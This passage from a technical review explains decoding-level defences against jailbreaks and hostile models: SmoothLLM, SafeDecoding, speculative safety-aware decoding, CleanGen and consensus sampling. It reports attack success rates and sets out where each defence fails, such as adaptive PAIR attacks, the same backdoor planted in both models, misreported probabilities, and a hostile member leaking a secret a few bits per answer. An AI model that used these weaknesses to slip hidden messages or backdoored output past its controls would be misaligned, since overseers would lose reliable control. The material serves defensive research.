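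The repair step helps against GCG, since removing it raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 from 1.0% to 10.3%. It is less certain that this step also explains the better accuracy on harmless instructions, because the experiment without it measured only attack success. Much of that gain could come just from the fact that disrupt-and-rectify answers the original prompt whenever it passes the vote, while SmoothLLM answers a damaged one.

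The word "guaranteed" in the title refers to a condition on α. For the vote to fail with probability at most δ, it is enough that

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

With ten copies and δ = 0.05, the bound requires an α of 0.89. Lin, Niu and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact formula for the vote gives a requirement of only about 0.70. With two copies, the bound requires a probability of 1.37, which is impossible, whereas the exact figure is 0.78. The theorem also doesn't show that any attack meets the condition. To connect α with the amount of disruption, Lin, Niu and colleagues assume that α rises at least in proportion to q, which again assumes that attacks are fragile.

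### When the attacker knows about the vote

GCG cannot calculate how a change to the prompt would affect SmoothLLM's final answer, because SmoothLLM makes random changes and then takes a vote. Robey and colleagues therefore ran GCG on a stand-in for SmoothLLM that changes tokens instead of characters, and tested the resulting strings on SmoothLLM itself. These strings worked no better than ordinary GCG strings. This suggests that one indirect attack is ineffective, but a closer stand-in might produce stronger strings.

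PAIR needs only the target's answers, so an attacker can run it directly against the defended system. Lin, Niu and colleagues did this and found that the success rate on Qwen2.5 rose from 24% to 28% with SmoothLLM and from 10% to 12% with disrupt-and-rectify. On GPT-3.5, the rates rose from 34% to 40% and from 12% to 16%, respectively. The increases are small, but PAIR was not designed to withstand random changes or rewording.

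Ji and colleagues found a larger effect for SemanticSmooth. When they reused PAIR prompts made for undefended Vicuna, the defence blocked 80% of those that had worked. When they ran PAIR against the defended model, it succeeded on 34% of requests, compared with 76% without the defence, a reduction of only 55%. For AutoDAN, the reduction shrank from 74% to 53%. Tests that use attack prompts made for an undefended model therefore overstate how well rewording works.

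### What N copies cost

An operator has to generate and judge N answers for every prompt, harmless or not. Disrupt-and-rectify also rewords each copy and, if the vote allows the prompt, generates another answer to the original.

The delay depends on how many copies the hardware can process at once. SmoothLLM's time per prompt on Vicuna rose only from about 3.5 seconds with two copies to 4.2 with ten. Disrupt-and-rectify took 0.7 seconds with one copy, 1.6 with two and 7.7 with ten, so its time grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies. Processing copies in parallel shortens the wait, but the model still has to generate all the answers.

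An operator can save most of this by using fewer copies. When disrupt-and-rectify used two copies on Llama 2, GCG attacks succeeded 0.5 to 1.0% of the time, depending on the kind of disruption, compared with 0 to 0.8% for ten copies. Lin, Niu and colleagues compared the two settings only against GCG, where α is high. Two copies also make wrong refusals more likely, since one refusal is enough to block the user.

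Robey and colleagues argue that an attack takes much more computing time than the defence, because GCG needs about 90 minutes to make a string that SmoothLLM can block in four seconds. This doesn't hold for attacks in ordinary language. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* introduced one such attack, PAIR. An operator who makes ten copies of each prompt has to generate 200 answers to twenty queries.

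## Mixing the next-token probabilities of two models

Smoothing requires several complete answers to every prompt. An operator can instead run two models on the same text, combine their next-token probabilities and pick each token from the mixture, which produces a single answer. If an attack works on one model but not the other, the mixture may still favour a refusal.

### Steering with an expert and an anti-expert

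An early method of this kind dealt with offensive language, not jailbreaks. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered a base model with two others: an expert trained on text with a desired property, and an anti-expert trained on text with the opposite property. Let z(v) be the base model's score for token v before the softmax, and let z⁺(v) and z⁻(v) be the scores from the expert and the anti-expert. The new score is

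z(v) + α × (z⁺(v) − z⁻(v)),

where α sets the strength of the steering. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies p(v) by (p⁺(v) / p⁻(v))^α and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the base model gives an insult a probability of 0.6 and a neutral word 0.4. The expert gives each 0.5, while the anti-expert gives the insult 0.8 and the neutral word 0.2. At α = 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.4 × 0.5/0.2 = 1, so the insult's probability drops to 0.27 after normalisation. At α = 2, the setting Liu and colleagues used against offensive language, it drops to 0.09.

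The expert model was trained on online comments that readers had marked as non-toxic, and the anti-expert on comments marked as toxic. Subtracting the anti-expert's predictions from the expert's largely cancels what the two models have in common, such as the style of a comment section. GPT-2 Large continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each, with and without steering by this difference. An automatic classifier found at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the prompts without steering and 12.8% with it. The expert alone produced one for 46.4% of the prompts, so most of the benefit came from the contrast with the anti-expert.

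The steered text was somewhat less natural, as measured by a larger model. People who compared single continuations also found a smaller improvement than the classifier measured. They rated the steered text less toxic than the original only 10% more often than the reverse, presumably because most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless.

### How SafeDecoding works

SafeDecoding, by Xu and colleagues, uses similar arithmetic to defend against jailbreaks. It needs only one extra model, a copy of the original with additional safety training, and it mixes the two models' next-token probabilities instead of their scores.

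To make the copy, the operator has the original model write refusals to 36 harmful requests. GPT-4 discards any answer that doesn't clearly refuse, and the operator trains the copy on the rest, at most 72 answers. This takes less than a minute. When a prompt arrives, the software:

1. runs both models on the text so far and ranks each model's tokens by probability;
2. takes the top k tokens from each list, using the smallest k that leaves at least c tokens in common, and discards all tokens that are not in both lists;
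3. gives each remaining token v the value p(v) + α × (p′(v) − p(v)), where p is the original model's probability and p′ the copy's;
4. rescales these values to add up to 1 and picks a token;
5. repeats this for the first m tokens, then lets the original model write the rest alone.

The default settings are c = 5, α = 3 and m = 2. Requiring both models to rank a token highly is meant to keep out tokens that make no sense in context. Xu and colleagues train on the model's own refusals for the same reason, since training on public examples can change a model's usual opening words so much that the two models' lists of top-ranked tokens share few sensible ones.

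SafeDecoding stops mixing the two models' probabilities after two tokens, which saves computation and limits the influence of the copy, which is too cautious to be a good assistant. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored from 1 to 10, the copy of Vicuna scored 3.46 by itself, while the original scored 6.70 and SafeDecoding scored 6.63. But two tokens are enough only if the opening words determine whether the model refuses.

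### One token by hand

Suppose a jailbreak leads the original model to give "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and "I", the start of "I cannot", 0.08. The tuned copy gives them 0.05 and 0.90. At α = 0.25, the values before rescaling are

"Sure": 0.90 + 0.25 × (0.05 − 0.90) = 0.6875

"I": 0.08 + 0.25 × (0.90 − 0.08) = 0.285

so the model will probably still comply. At α = 0.5, "Sure" has 0.475 and "I" has 0.49, and a refusal has narrowly become the more likely opening.

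At α = 1, the values are the copy's own probabilities, and a higher α exaggerates the difference between the two models. The default of 3 gives −1.65 for "Sure" and 2.54 for "I". Probabilities can't be negative, and rescaling doesn't fix this. The negative values make no difference in the main experiments, because Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest value. An operator who samples at random would first have to remove the negative values, for example by setting them to zero.

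If the attack works equally well on both models, the copy also gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and "I" 0.08. Every difference p′(v) − p(v) is then zero, and the mixture is the same as the original at any weight. SafeDecoding can therefore help only if the extra training changed the copy's response to that particular attack.

The mixture can refuse even when the copy alone would comply. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 0.90 and "I" 0.08, while the copy gives them 0.70 and 0.25. Both models would comply, but at α = 3 the mixture's values are 0.90 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.30 for "Sure" and 0.08 + 3 × 0.17 = 0.59 for "I", so it refuses. At this weight, "I" wins whenever the copy's margin in favour of "Sure" is less than two thirds of the original's. This may explain why the mixture resisted some attacks better than the copy did alone. PAIR succeeded on 18% of requests with the tuned copy of Vicuna,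 but on only 4% with SafeDecoding.

The same exaggeration can block harmless requests. For a question about killing a Python process, the original model might give "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "I" 0.15, while the copy that refuses more often gives them 0.55 and 0.40. Either model alone would answer, but the combined values at α = 3 are 0.05 and 0.90, so the user gets a refusal.

### How well SafeDecoding held up

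In the original tests on Vicuna without a defence, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception (which nests the request in layers of fiction) succeeded on 88 to 100% of requests. With SafeDecoding, they succeeded on 0 to 4%, according to a keyword judge. GPT-4's harm ratings also fell, from between 3.6 and 4.9 out of 5 to at most 1.22, so the improvement did not come only from adding refusal phrases.

The defence was much weaker on Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 that its developer had trained without safety restrictions. Dolphin still complied with 66% of plainly harmful requests according to the keyword judge, down from 90% without the defence. The DeepInception attack still succeeded every time, and the average harm rating of Dolphin's answers to it rose from 3.04 to 3.60. Xu and colleagues had to change Dolphin's system prompt before it produced any refusals they could use to train the copy.

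They also found that 31 of 250 responses, about one in eight, began with a refusal and then complied, though they call such cases rare. This weakness is to be expected, because the method hands control back to the attacked model after two tokens.

A later test of SafeDecoding on newer models found little benefit. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. SafeDecoding reduced the average attack success rate from 69.0% to 67.3% on Qwen and from 87.7% to 80.7% on Mistral. PAIR, which SafeDecoding had nearly stopped on Vicuna, still succeeded on 61% of requests with Mistral, compared with 67% without a defence.

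Zhao and colleagues were testing SafeDecoding as a competitor to their own method, so they had less reason to find its best settings. Even for harmful requests without any attack, SafeDecoding raised the share that Mistral blocked only from 44% to 63%, which suggests that their tuned copy was weak. But an operator would have the same difficulty tuning a copy of a model that rarely refuses, and the results for Dolphin also suggest this. The success on Vicuna is better treated as a result for one model and a few attacks from 2023 than as evidence that mixing works in general.

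### A small model that drafts and steers

In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) extended mixing to the whole answer. To limit the extra computation, they used a much smaller second model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They trained it on the kind of examples Qi and colleagues had developed, in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal.

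The method builds on speculative sampling, a common way of speeding up a language model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model evaluates them all in one pass. Normally the small model only saves time and has no effect on what the large model would write. Wang and colleagues also let it influence the choice of tokens:

1. TinyLlama drafts three tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities at all three positions.
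2. At each position, the software mixes the two models' probabilities with the SafeDecoding formula and picks a token. If this differs from the drafted token, the software keeps the new one and discards the rest of the draft.
3. After every seven tokens, it computes the match ratio, the share of those tokens for which the draft and the mixture agreed.
4. If the ratio is high, it chooses the next tokens mainly from those that both models rank highly, with a low weight on the small model. If the ratio is low, it also considers tokens that only one model ranks highly, and gives the small model more weight.

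A low ratio suggests a jailbreak because the models tend to agree about harmless requests, but during a jailbreak the large model complies while the small one tries to refuse. The threshold starts at 0.6. If the models agree on five tokens out of seven (0.71), the software stays in the mode that favours usefulness. If they agree on three (0.43), it switches to the mode that favours safety. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix reverses these two cases by mistake.

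The wider choice of tokens matters in the middle of an answer. Once the large model has begun to comply, it may rank a word that would start a refusal so low that SafeDecoding would discard it. Suppose the word has a probability of 0.0001 in the large model and 0.90 in the small one. With a weight of 0.8 on the small model, the word's combined value is about 0.72, and the mixture can break off the harmful answer.

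Wang and colleagues compared this method, abbreviated SSD, with SafeDecoding. A language model judged the attacks and false refusals.

| Test | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna: attacker supplies 20 tokens of a harmful answer | 68.8% | 68.8% | 10.3% |
| Llama 2 7B: attacker supplies 20 tokens | 34.2% | 34.5% | 5.8% |
| Vicuna: PAIR | 80% | 4% | 18% |
| Vicuna: GCG | 86% | 0% | 10% |
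| Llama 2 7B: false refusals on XSTest | 20.0% | 28.4% | 20.8% |
| Vicuna: score on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24.6% | 15.5% | 22.4% |
| Vicuna: time per token | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.92 |

A rival team using a different judge obtained figures for PAIR and GCG that support the original claims about SafeDecoding on Vicuna. But SafeDecoding had no effect when the attacker supplied the opening of the answer, because the two tokens it corrected were then in the middle of a text that was already harmful. SSD did much better against that attack and somewhat worse against the others. Wang and colleagues think the difference in conversational style between TinyLlama and Vicuna may be the reason.

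Ratings of general helpfulness fell by less than 4% with SSD, but the loss in mathematics was sometimes larger. On Llama 2 13B, the GSM8K score dropped from 32.3% to 26.5%. A model with 1.1 billion parameters is poor at mathematics, and the match ratio doesn't distinguish disagreement about safety from disagreement about a sum. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a small Llama 3.2 model as the drafter, the GSM8K score fell from 81.8% to 75.2%, while attack success with 20 supplied tokens fell from 49.8% to 5.9%. Training the large model on the safety examples cut attack success further, to 1.5%, but reduced its GSM8K score to 10.3%. SSD was the better compromise for an operator without the resources to retrain the model carefully.

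SSD also cut time per token to 0.89 of the undefended figure on Llama 2 7B and 0.71 on Llama 2 13B, but the undefended models didn't use speculative sampling. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes speculative sampling as a standard technique that is rapidly becoming a default. An operator who already uses it would gain less speed from SSD and might even lose some, since every extra disagreement between the draft and the mixture wastes drafted tokens.

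### Comparing probabilities to suppress a backdoor

A safety-tuned copy of a model is a poor defence against a backdoor because it starts with the same weights and may keep the hidden behaviour. *CleanGen*, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), therefore compares the suspect model with a separate reference model. When the trigger is present, a backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen words a very high probability, while a model without that backdoor should not.

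The suspect model writes four tokens, and the software computes the probability of each under both models. A token's suspicion score is

s = p(v) / p_ref(v).

If the score is 20 or more, the software discards the token and everything after it, the reference model supplies a replacement, and the suspect model continues. A token with probability 0.90 in the suspect model and 0.03 in the reference model has a score of 30, so the software replaces it. If the reference model gives it 0.06, the score is 15 and the token stays. Because no probability exceeds 1, the software never replaces a token to which the reference model gives a probability above 5%. The suspect model can therefore still select among ordinary continuations, and the software replaced fewer than 5% of its tokens on prompts without a trigger.

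Li and colleagues tested five published backdoors, which made 7-billion-parameter models promote a brand, slant their opinions, insert a line of code or answer harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 20% to 77% of the time without a defence and 0% to 3% of the time with CleanGen. CleanGen hardly changed scores on the first round of MT-Bench. Further training on clean data was much less reliable and left one backdoor with a 76% success rate. This supports the worry that a safety-tuned copy would inherit the behaviour it is supposed to correct.

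CleanGen took 1.30 times as long per token on average. Checking one token at a time raised this to 1.85, because the reference model had to run at every step. Checking twenty at a time raised it to 1.93, because each replacement meant discarding more text.

The defence can still work if the reference model has a backdoor from a different attacker. In tests of this case, attack success rates stayed at or below 5%. But if the same attacker has planted the same backdoor in both models, both give the attacker's chosen words a high probability, so the ratio is close to 1 and the software replaces nothing. An attacker could do this without access to the operator's systems, for example by poisoning a public dataset that both models' developers train on.

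### Limits of mixing

All of these methods need a shared vocabulary, which usually makes it hardest to mix the models that would complement each other best, those from different developers. Xu and colleagues showed that one safety-tuned model can serve several others, at least among three models descended from Llama. They trained a version of Vicuna on refusals from various models, and in SafeDecoding it worked about as well for Llama 2 and Guanaco as those models' own tuned copies did.

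The operator also needs access to the probabilities. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's commercial interface, which returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, and reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%. The method would not work if the token needed for a refusal were outside the top 100, or if the provider returned no probabilities. Someone who controls a model's decoding can also use the same arithmetic to weaken its safety training, a misuse that Liu and colleagues acknowledged.

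Choosing how long to keep mixing is difficult. Mixing only the first tokens leaves the rest of the answer unprotected, but mixing at every token gives the cautious model more chances to refuse. When Wang and colleagues used TinyLlama to steer Llama 2 13B by a single fixed rule, a high weight made the model refuse too often and become much less useful, while a low weight gave too little protection.

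SSD avoids most of this over-refusal, at least on Llama 2, by changing its mixing weight during generation. On the same model, SafeDecoding raised false refusals on XSTest from 20.0% to 28.4% when a language model classified the responses, but from 26.8% to 65.6% when refusals were counted by searching for refusal phrases. The gap suggests that many answers opened like a refusal and then helped anyway, as one might expect when only the first two tokens come from the mixture.

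Some newer defences don't mix probabilities. In SafeSpec, a small classifier reads the large model's activations after each segment of the answer. If it detects harm, the software goes back, inserts a safety reminder and tries several new continuations. *TrajGuard* (2026) groups SafeDecoding and its successors as methods that use an additional safety model to reweight tokens, and proposes monitoring how the original model's activations change during the answer instead. Zhao and colleagues interrupt the answer at random points and measure how likely a tuned version of the model is to call the text illegal and unethical. Their method blocked 95.1% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 32.7% for SafeDecoding in the same tests. All three approaches look for signs that the model has detected harm, so they offer little protection against a hidden message or a flaw that looks like ordinary code.

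Comparing probabilities could in principle expose such content, but checking one token at a time can miss it. Suppose each of ten tokens is ten times as probable under the suspect model as under the reference model. CleanGen would keep them all because each ratio is below its threshold of 20, yet the ten tokens together are ten billion times as probable under the suspect model. Comparing whole answers would reveal the difference.

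## Consensus sampling, which answers only where several models agree

Researchers first compared the probabilities of whole answers as a way to prevent copyright infringement. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) wanted to let developers train on copyrighted works without the model reproducing them. A model that has memorised a poem gives it a high probability, while a model that has never seen the poem gives it a probability close to zero.

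### The copyright method and its successor

In their method, CP-Δ, the developer splits the training data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. If the two models give an answer y the probabilities q₁(y) and q₂(y), the combined model gives it

p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the smaller probabilities over all answers. (A second version uses the geometric mean of the two probabilities instead of the smaller one.)

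Suppose the first model responds to a prompt by reciting a poem from its half of the data 50% of the time, and the second recites a different poem 50% of the time. Otherwise, both write original verses with the same probabilities. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is zero for each poem, so the combined model never recites either one. The smaller probabilities of the original verses add up to 0.5, so Z is 0.5, and dividing by Z doubles the probability of each original verse.

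In general, p(y) is at most q₁(y)/Z and at most q₂(y)/Z, and one of the two models was trained without the copyrighted work. If that model would reproduce a passage with a probability of one in a billion and Z is 0.5, the combined model's probability of reproducing it is at most two in a billion. Vyas and colleagues call a model k-near access-free if its probability of producing any given answer is at most 2ᵏ times that of a model without access to the work. Here k is log₂(1/Z), which is one bit when Z is 0.5.

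Z is infeasible to compute for long answers because it is a sum over too many possible answers. Vyas and colleagues avoid the calculation by repeatedly drawing an answer y from the first model until they accept one. They accept y with probability q₂(y)/q₁(y), or always if the ratio is above 1. Each draw is accepted with probability Z, and the accepted answers have exactly the distribution p(y).

Vyas and colleagues tested a related rule on a model that generates small pictures, after adding many copies of two particular pictures to its training data. The rule rejected an image if the model gave it a probability more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times that given by either of two models trained on half the data each. It rejected 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 accepted images copied the two pictures. Such a large factor can still prevent copying because, by their estimate, a model that wasn't trained on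 a picture would produce an exact copy with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, which remains tiny when multiplied by 2⁵⁰⁰.

For text, they applied CP-Δ to one token at a time. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, found that this version still copies long passages, because it ignores which of the two models has dominated the text so far. Their method, CP-Fuse, gives each token v the score

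log p(v) = α log p₁(v) + β log p₂(v) + constant,

and chooses the weights α and β again at every token. The model under which the existing text is more probable gets less weight. Abad and colleagues prove that, at each step, either the two models are expected to give the extended text equal log-probabilities, or the next token comes entirely from the less dominant model.

To test CP-Fuse, Abad and colleagues trained two models on 3,000 examples each, 50 times over, until the models recited their training data. In the worst 5% of cases, the Python models copied passages of about 1,400 characters. Token-by-token CP-Δ reduced this to about 280 characters and CP-Fuse to about 70. Abad and colleagues report a reduction in copying of more than 25-fold, although for Python it was about 21-fold. CP-Fuse also solved 47% of the problems in one programming test, compared with 42 to 43% for the single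 models.

CP-Fuse is practical for long texts, but it lacks CP-Δ's limit on the probability of copying. It also assumes that no adversary controls either model's probabilities. A model controlled by an adversary could end up determining the next token alone if it gave the text so far a tiny probability. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a way to limit how far each token's probabilities may diverge from those of a safe model. These limits add up to a guaranteed limit for the whole text, but the operator has to know which model is safe.

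### How consensus sampling works

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir adapted CP-Δ to groups of k models in which some may be hostile and the operator doesn't know which. Suppose three models can give a prompt two acceptable answers, a and b, or an unsafe answer, u. Two ordinary models give a, b and u probabilities of (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). The third model is hostile and always answers u. An operator who picked a model at random would get u with probability 0.34.

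Kalai and colleagues begin with a simpler remedy, which gives each answer its median probability among the members and then rescales. The medians are 0.50, 0.39 and 0.01, so u has a probability of about 0.011 after rescaling. The hostile member cannot move a median outside the range set by the two ordinary members.

How well this works depends on the overlap of the safe members, which is the sum, over all answers, of the smallest probability that any safe member gives to each answer. Here it is 0.50 + 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.90. If more than half of the members are safe, the risk of the median method is at most the sum of the safe members' risks divided by their overlap, here 0.02/0.90 ≈ 0.022. But there is no known way to sample efficiently from the median probabilities of long answers.

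Consensus sampling solves this problem by drawing answers and rejecting some of them. The operator chooses s, the number of members assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. For each prompt, the software:

1. picks a member at random and draws an answer y from it;
2. computes the probability of y under all k members;
3. divides the mean of the s smallest probabilities by the mean of all k;
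4. returns y with a probability equal to this ratio, and otherwise starts another round;
5. abstains after R unsuccessful rounds.

The ratio is 1 when all members give the answer the same probability. It is close to zero when only members outside the s lowest give the answer a high probability. With s = 1, the software uses only the smallest probability, as CP-Δ does.

The table applies these steps to the three models, with s = 2.

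| Answer | Ordinary members | Hostile member | Mean of two smallest | Mean of all three | Chance of release if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.367 | 68% |
| b | 0.39 and 0.49 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.293 | 66% |
| u | 0.01 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 3% |

In one round, the software draws a with probability 0.367 and releases it 68% of the time, so it returns a with probability 0.25. The same multiplication gives 0.195 for b and 0.01 for u. The round therefore produces an answer with probability Z = 0.25 + 0.195 + 0.01 = 0.455.

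With R = 3, the software abstains if all three rounds fail, which happens with probability 0.545³ ≈ 0.16. Of the answers it does return, 0.01/0.455 ≈ 2.2% are unsafe, so the overall risk of returning an unsafe answer is 0.84 × 0.022 ≈ 0.018. Either ordinary member alone would be safer, with a risk of 0.01, but the operator doesn't know which members those are.

### Why the risk is limited

Let m(y) be the mean of the s smallest probabilities that the k models give to y. In each round, the software draws y with probability equal to the mean of all k probabilities, then accepts it with probability m(y) divided by that mean. Multiplying the two gives m(y), the probability of returning y in that round.

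Over R rounds, the probability of returning y is at most R × m(y). Adding this up over the unsafe set U gives a risk of at most R times the sum of m(y) over U. Now take any s members. For every answer, m(y) is no larger than the mean probability under those members, because m(y) uses the s smallest values. The sum of m(y) over U is therefore no larger than those members' mean risk. Since this holds for any s members, it holds for the safest ones:

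risk ≤ R × (mean risk of the s safest members).

In the example, the limit is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The proof requires no knowledge of which answers are in U and no assumptions about the other k − s members. Kalai and colleagues call any method that meets this limit R-robust.

Abstention is simpler. If Z is the sum of m(y) over all answers, each round fails with probability 1 − Z, so the software abstains with probability

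(1 − Z)ᴿ.

A higher R makes abstention rarer and raises the limit on risk. The actual risk can stay well below the limit because the software stops at the first answer it accepts. The exact probability of returning y is m(y) × (1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ)/Z, which never exceeds m(y)/Z. With ten rounds in the example, abstention falls to 0.2% and the limit on risk rises to 0.10, but the actual risk is 0.022.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that any other way of combining the same probabilities either abstains more often or has a larger worst-case ratio between the probability of an answer and its mean probability under some s members. This result covers the worst case, in which any s members might be the safe ones and any answer might be unsafe. A method with more information, such as one that also reads the answer, could do better.

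### How much a hostile member can leak

The same reasoning limits how much secret information a hostile member can put into an answer. A different procedure could draw all R answers from the safe members, then go through them in order and accept each with a probability that also depends on the hostile members' probabilities. Kalai and colleagues prove that this procedure returns every answer with exactly the same probability as consensus sampling does.

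The hostile members can therefore affect only which of the R draws the software returns, or whether it abstains. In the worked case, the hostile member's zeros for a and b make the software reject more than half of the safe draws, while it accepts every u. But an ordinary member has to produce u first, and each draw has only a 1% chance of being u.

A choice among R + 1 possibilities can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 3, this is two bits, whereas Kalai and colleagues needed 67 bits for a card number. If the secret is related to the prompt, the safe members' answers may also reveal some of it, and the limit then applies only to the additional information from the hostile members.

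### Two experiments

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 64-bit strings, using three sources and s = 2. One safe source chose every bit at random, and the other made each bit a 1 with probability 0.52. The hostile source encoded a message by fixing some bits at positions known only to someone with a key. In 20,000 trials per setting, consensus sampling suppressed longer messages more strongly, as the theory predicts.

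Very short messages got through, because the safe sources often produce them by chance. According to the formula, about 70% of the strings that consensus sampling returns would contain a one-bit message, slightly more than the 67% from picking a source at random. With an eight-bit message, the share would drop to about 1%, compared with 34% for a random source.

The second experiment used the 30 picture prompts and hidden card numbers. Two of the three sources were the ordinary image model, and the third was the version altered to hide a number. The last column of the table follows from the abstention formula. Both ordinary sources give an ordinary image the same probability and the third gives it zero, so Z is one half.

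| Method | Images with a hidden number | Abstention | Abstention predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random source | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0% | 37% | 50% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 0% | 23% | 25% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 0% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

With only 30 prompts, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 12% (95% confidence interval). This applies to both abstention at R = 4 and the hidden numbers. The true abstention rate is probably closer to the predicted 6%.

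The conditions also favoured the algorithm. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, whereas models from two companies would not. The altered source put all its probability on a single image, which made the difference in probabilities very large. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, and it shows that the algorithm works on real image probabilities when its assumptions hold.

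### Enough safe members

The operator has to choose s without knowing how many members are safe. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that assuming any particular number is "neither trivial nor inherently justified". Setting s too high includes an unsafe member's risk in the average used for the guarantee, while setting it too low makes the software abstain more often because more members need to agree. At s = 1, the guarantee requires only one safe member, but a single hostile member can force the software to abstain by giving every ordinary answer a probability of zero.

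A jailbreak can make several members unsafe at once. Suppose that in the worked case, one changes both ordinary members' probabilities to 0.15 for a, 0.05 for b and 0.80 for u, while the hostile member always answers u. The means of the two smallest probabilities for a, b and u are now 0.075, 0.025 and 0.80, so Z rises to 0.90. With three rounds, the software abstains on only one prompt in a thousand, and 89% of the answers it returns are unsafe. Picking a member at random would give an unsafe answer 87% of the time.

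This is consistent with the theorem, which sets no useful limit here because the mean risk of the two safest members is 0.80, and three times that is more than 1. The system rarely abstains because its members agree on the unsafe answer, and an operator who saw the low abstention rate might conclude that the system was working well.

The result is very different if the jailbreak works on only one model. Suppose all three models are ordinary, and the attack changes one model's probabilities to (0.15, 0.05, 0.80) while the other two keep theirs. With s = 2 and R = 3, the risk is 0.016 and the software abstains 9% of the time. The other two models outvote the jailbroken one, as happened with the hostile model, so consensus sampling protects against jailbreaks that don't transfer.

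In a talk in November 2025, Adam Kalai said the method is useful when unsafe answers are extremely unlikely under a safe model, which may not be true of jailbreaks. He suggested that a current model might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken. With R = 10, the guarantee would then allow a risk of 50%. He thought the method was better suited to hidden messages, deliberately flawed code and backdoors, since a model without the planted behaviour should almost never produce the same output by accident.

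The risk of a harmful output can be a large multiple of an ordinary model's risk and still be negligible if ordinary models rarely produce that output. If an ordinary model produces a particular 67-bit message with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁷, then even with 1,000 rounds, the risk is at most about 2⁻⁵⁷, or less than one in a hundred million billion. For backdoors, this holds only if the attacker has not planted the same one in too many of the models.

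Kalai and colleagues give two further reasons to use the method against misalignment, by which they mean AI systems pursuing different aims from their users'. First, few existing techniques offer robust protection, so the method may be worth its overhead. Second, making models more capable would not by itself solve the problem, because even a superintelligent inspector could not reliably find a well-hidden message. These reasons are weaker for ordinary jailbreaks, where a judge can often recognise the harmful answer by reading it.

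### True probabilities

Even with enough safe members, the guarantee can fail if the software uses probabilities that don't describe the process that actually produces the answers. In the image experiment, the software correctly assigned probability 1 to the altered source producing its particular image. But Zamir's steganography changes the program that picks the tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so probabilities computed from the weights alone would not reflect the change.

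If an operator let such a program produce images but computed their probabilities from the ordinary weights, all three sources would appear to give every image the same probability. The software would therefore release the first image it drew, and a third of the images would contain a hidden number, just as if the operator had picked a source at random.

The operator can avoid this by asking each member only for next-token probabilities and choosing the tokens with a trusted random number generator. A hostile member then has to change the probabilities to hide a message, which the comparison can detect. Kalai and colleagues note that checking that next-token probabilities add up to 1 is easy. Their analysis excludes adversaries who can misreport probabilities.

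Honest systems can also report inaccurate probabilities. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent identical queries to language models and got slightly different probabilities. One cause is that servers process queries in batches, and the other queries in a batch can affect the numerical result. Two programs running the same weights can also produce meaningfully different probabilities.

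Small errors in token probabilities compound in long answers. If each of 1,000 token probabilities has an independent random error of 1%, the probability of the whole answer is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. If all the errors go in the same direction, the factor is about 21,000. If an error makes the software release unsafe answers twice as often as it should, the limit on risk also doubles.

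For some models, the probability of an answer is hard to compute. Vyas and colleagues' image model can reach the same picture by many paths, each with its own probability, so they applied their rule to the whole path instead of the picture. A language model that writes private reasoning before its answer raises the same difficulty, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. The operator could compare the reasoning and the answer together, but two models are less likely to agree on both than on the answer alone.

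### One prompt at a time

The guarantee covers a single prompt, so the risk accumulates over many. In the worked case, a user who sends the prompt 38 times has about an even chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. A hostile model in the group can also spread a leak over several answers. At two bits per answer, it needs at least 34 answers to leak a 67-bit card number. An AI agent can easily call its model that often during one task, even if a person might not ask that many questions in a day. Kalai and colleagues leave agents and longer interactions to future work.

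The earlier copyright guarantee has the same gap. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still let users copy a work word for word. The guarantee applies only to a single prompt written independently of the training data. It doesn't cover a user who combines the answers to many prompts, or a prompt built from a work's ideas, which copyright law doesn't protect. An operator could limit the number of queries so that fewer leaks accumulate, but would also have to stop users from opening several accounts.

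### Overlap in long answers

Kalai and colleagues can prove a limit on abstention if more than half of the members are safe. With three members and s = 2, it is

abstention ≤ (1 − overlap/2)ᴿ,

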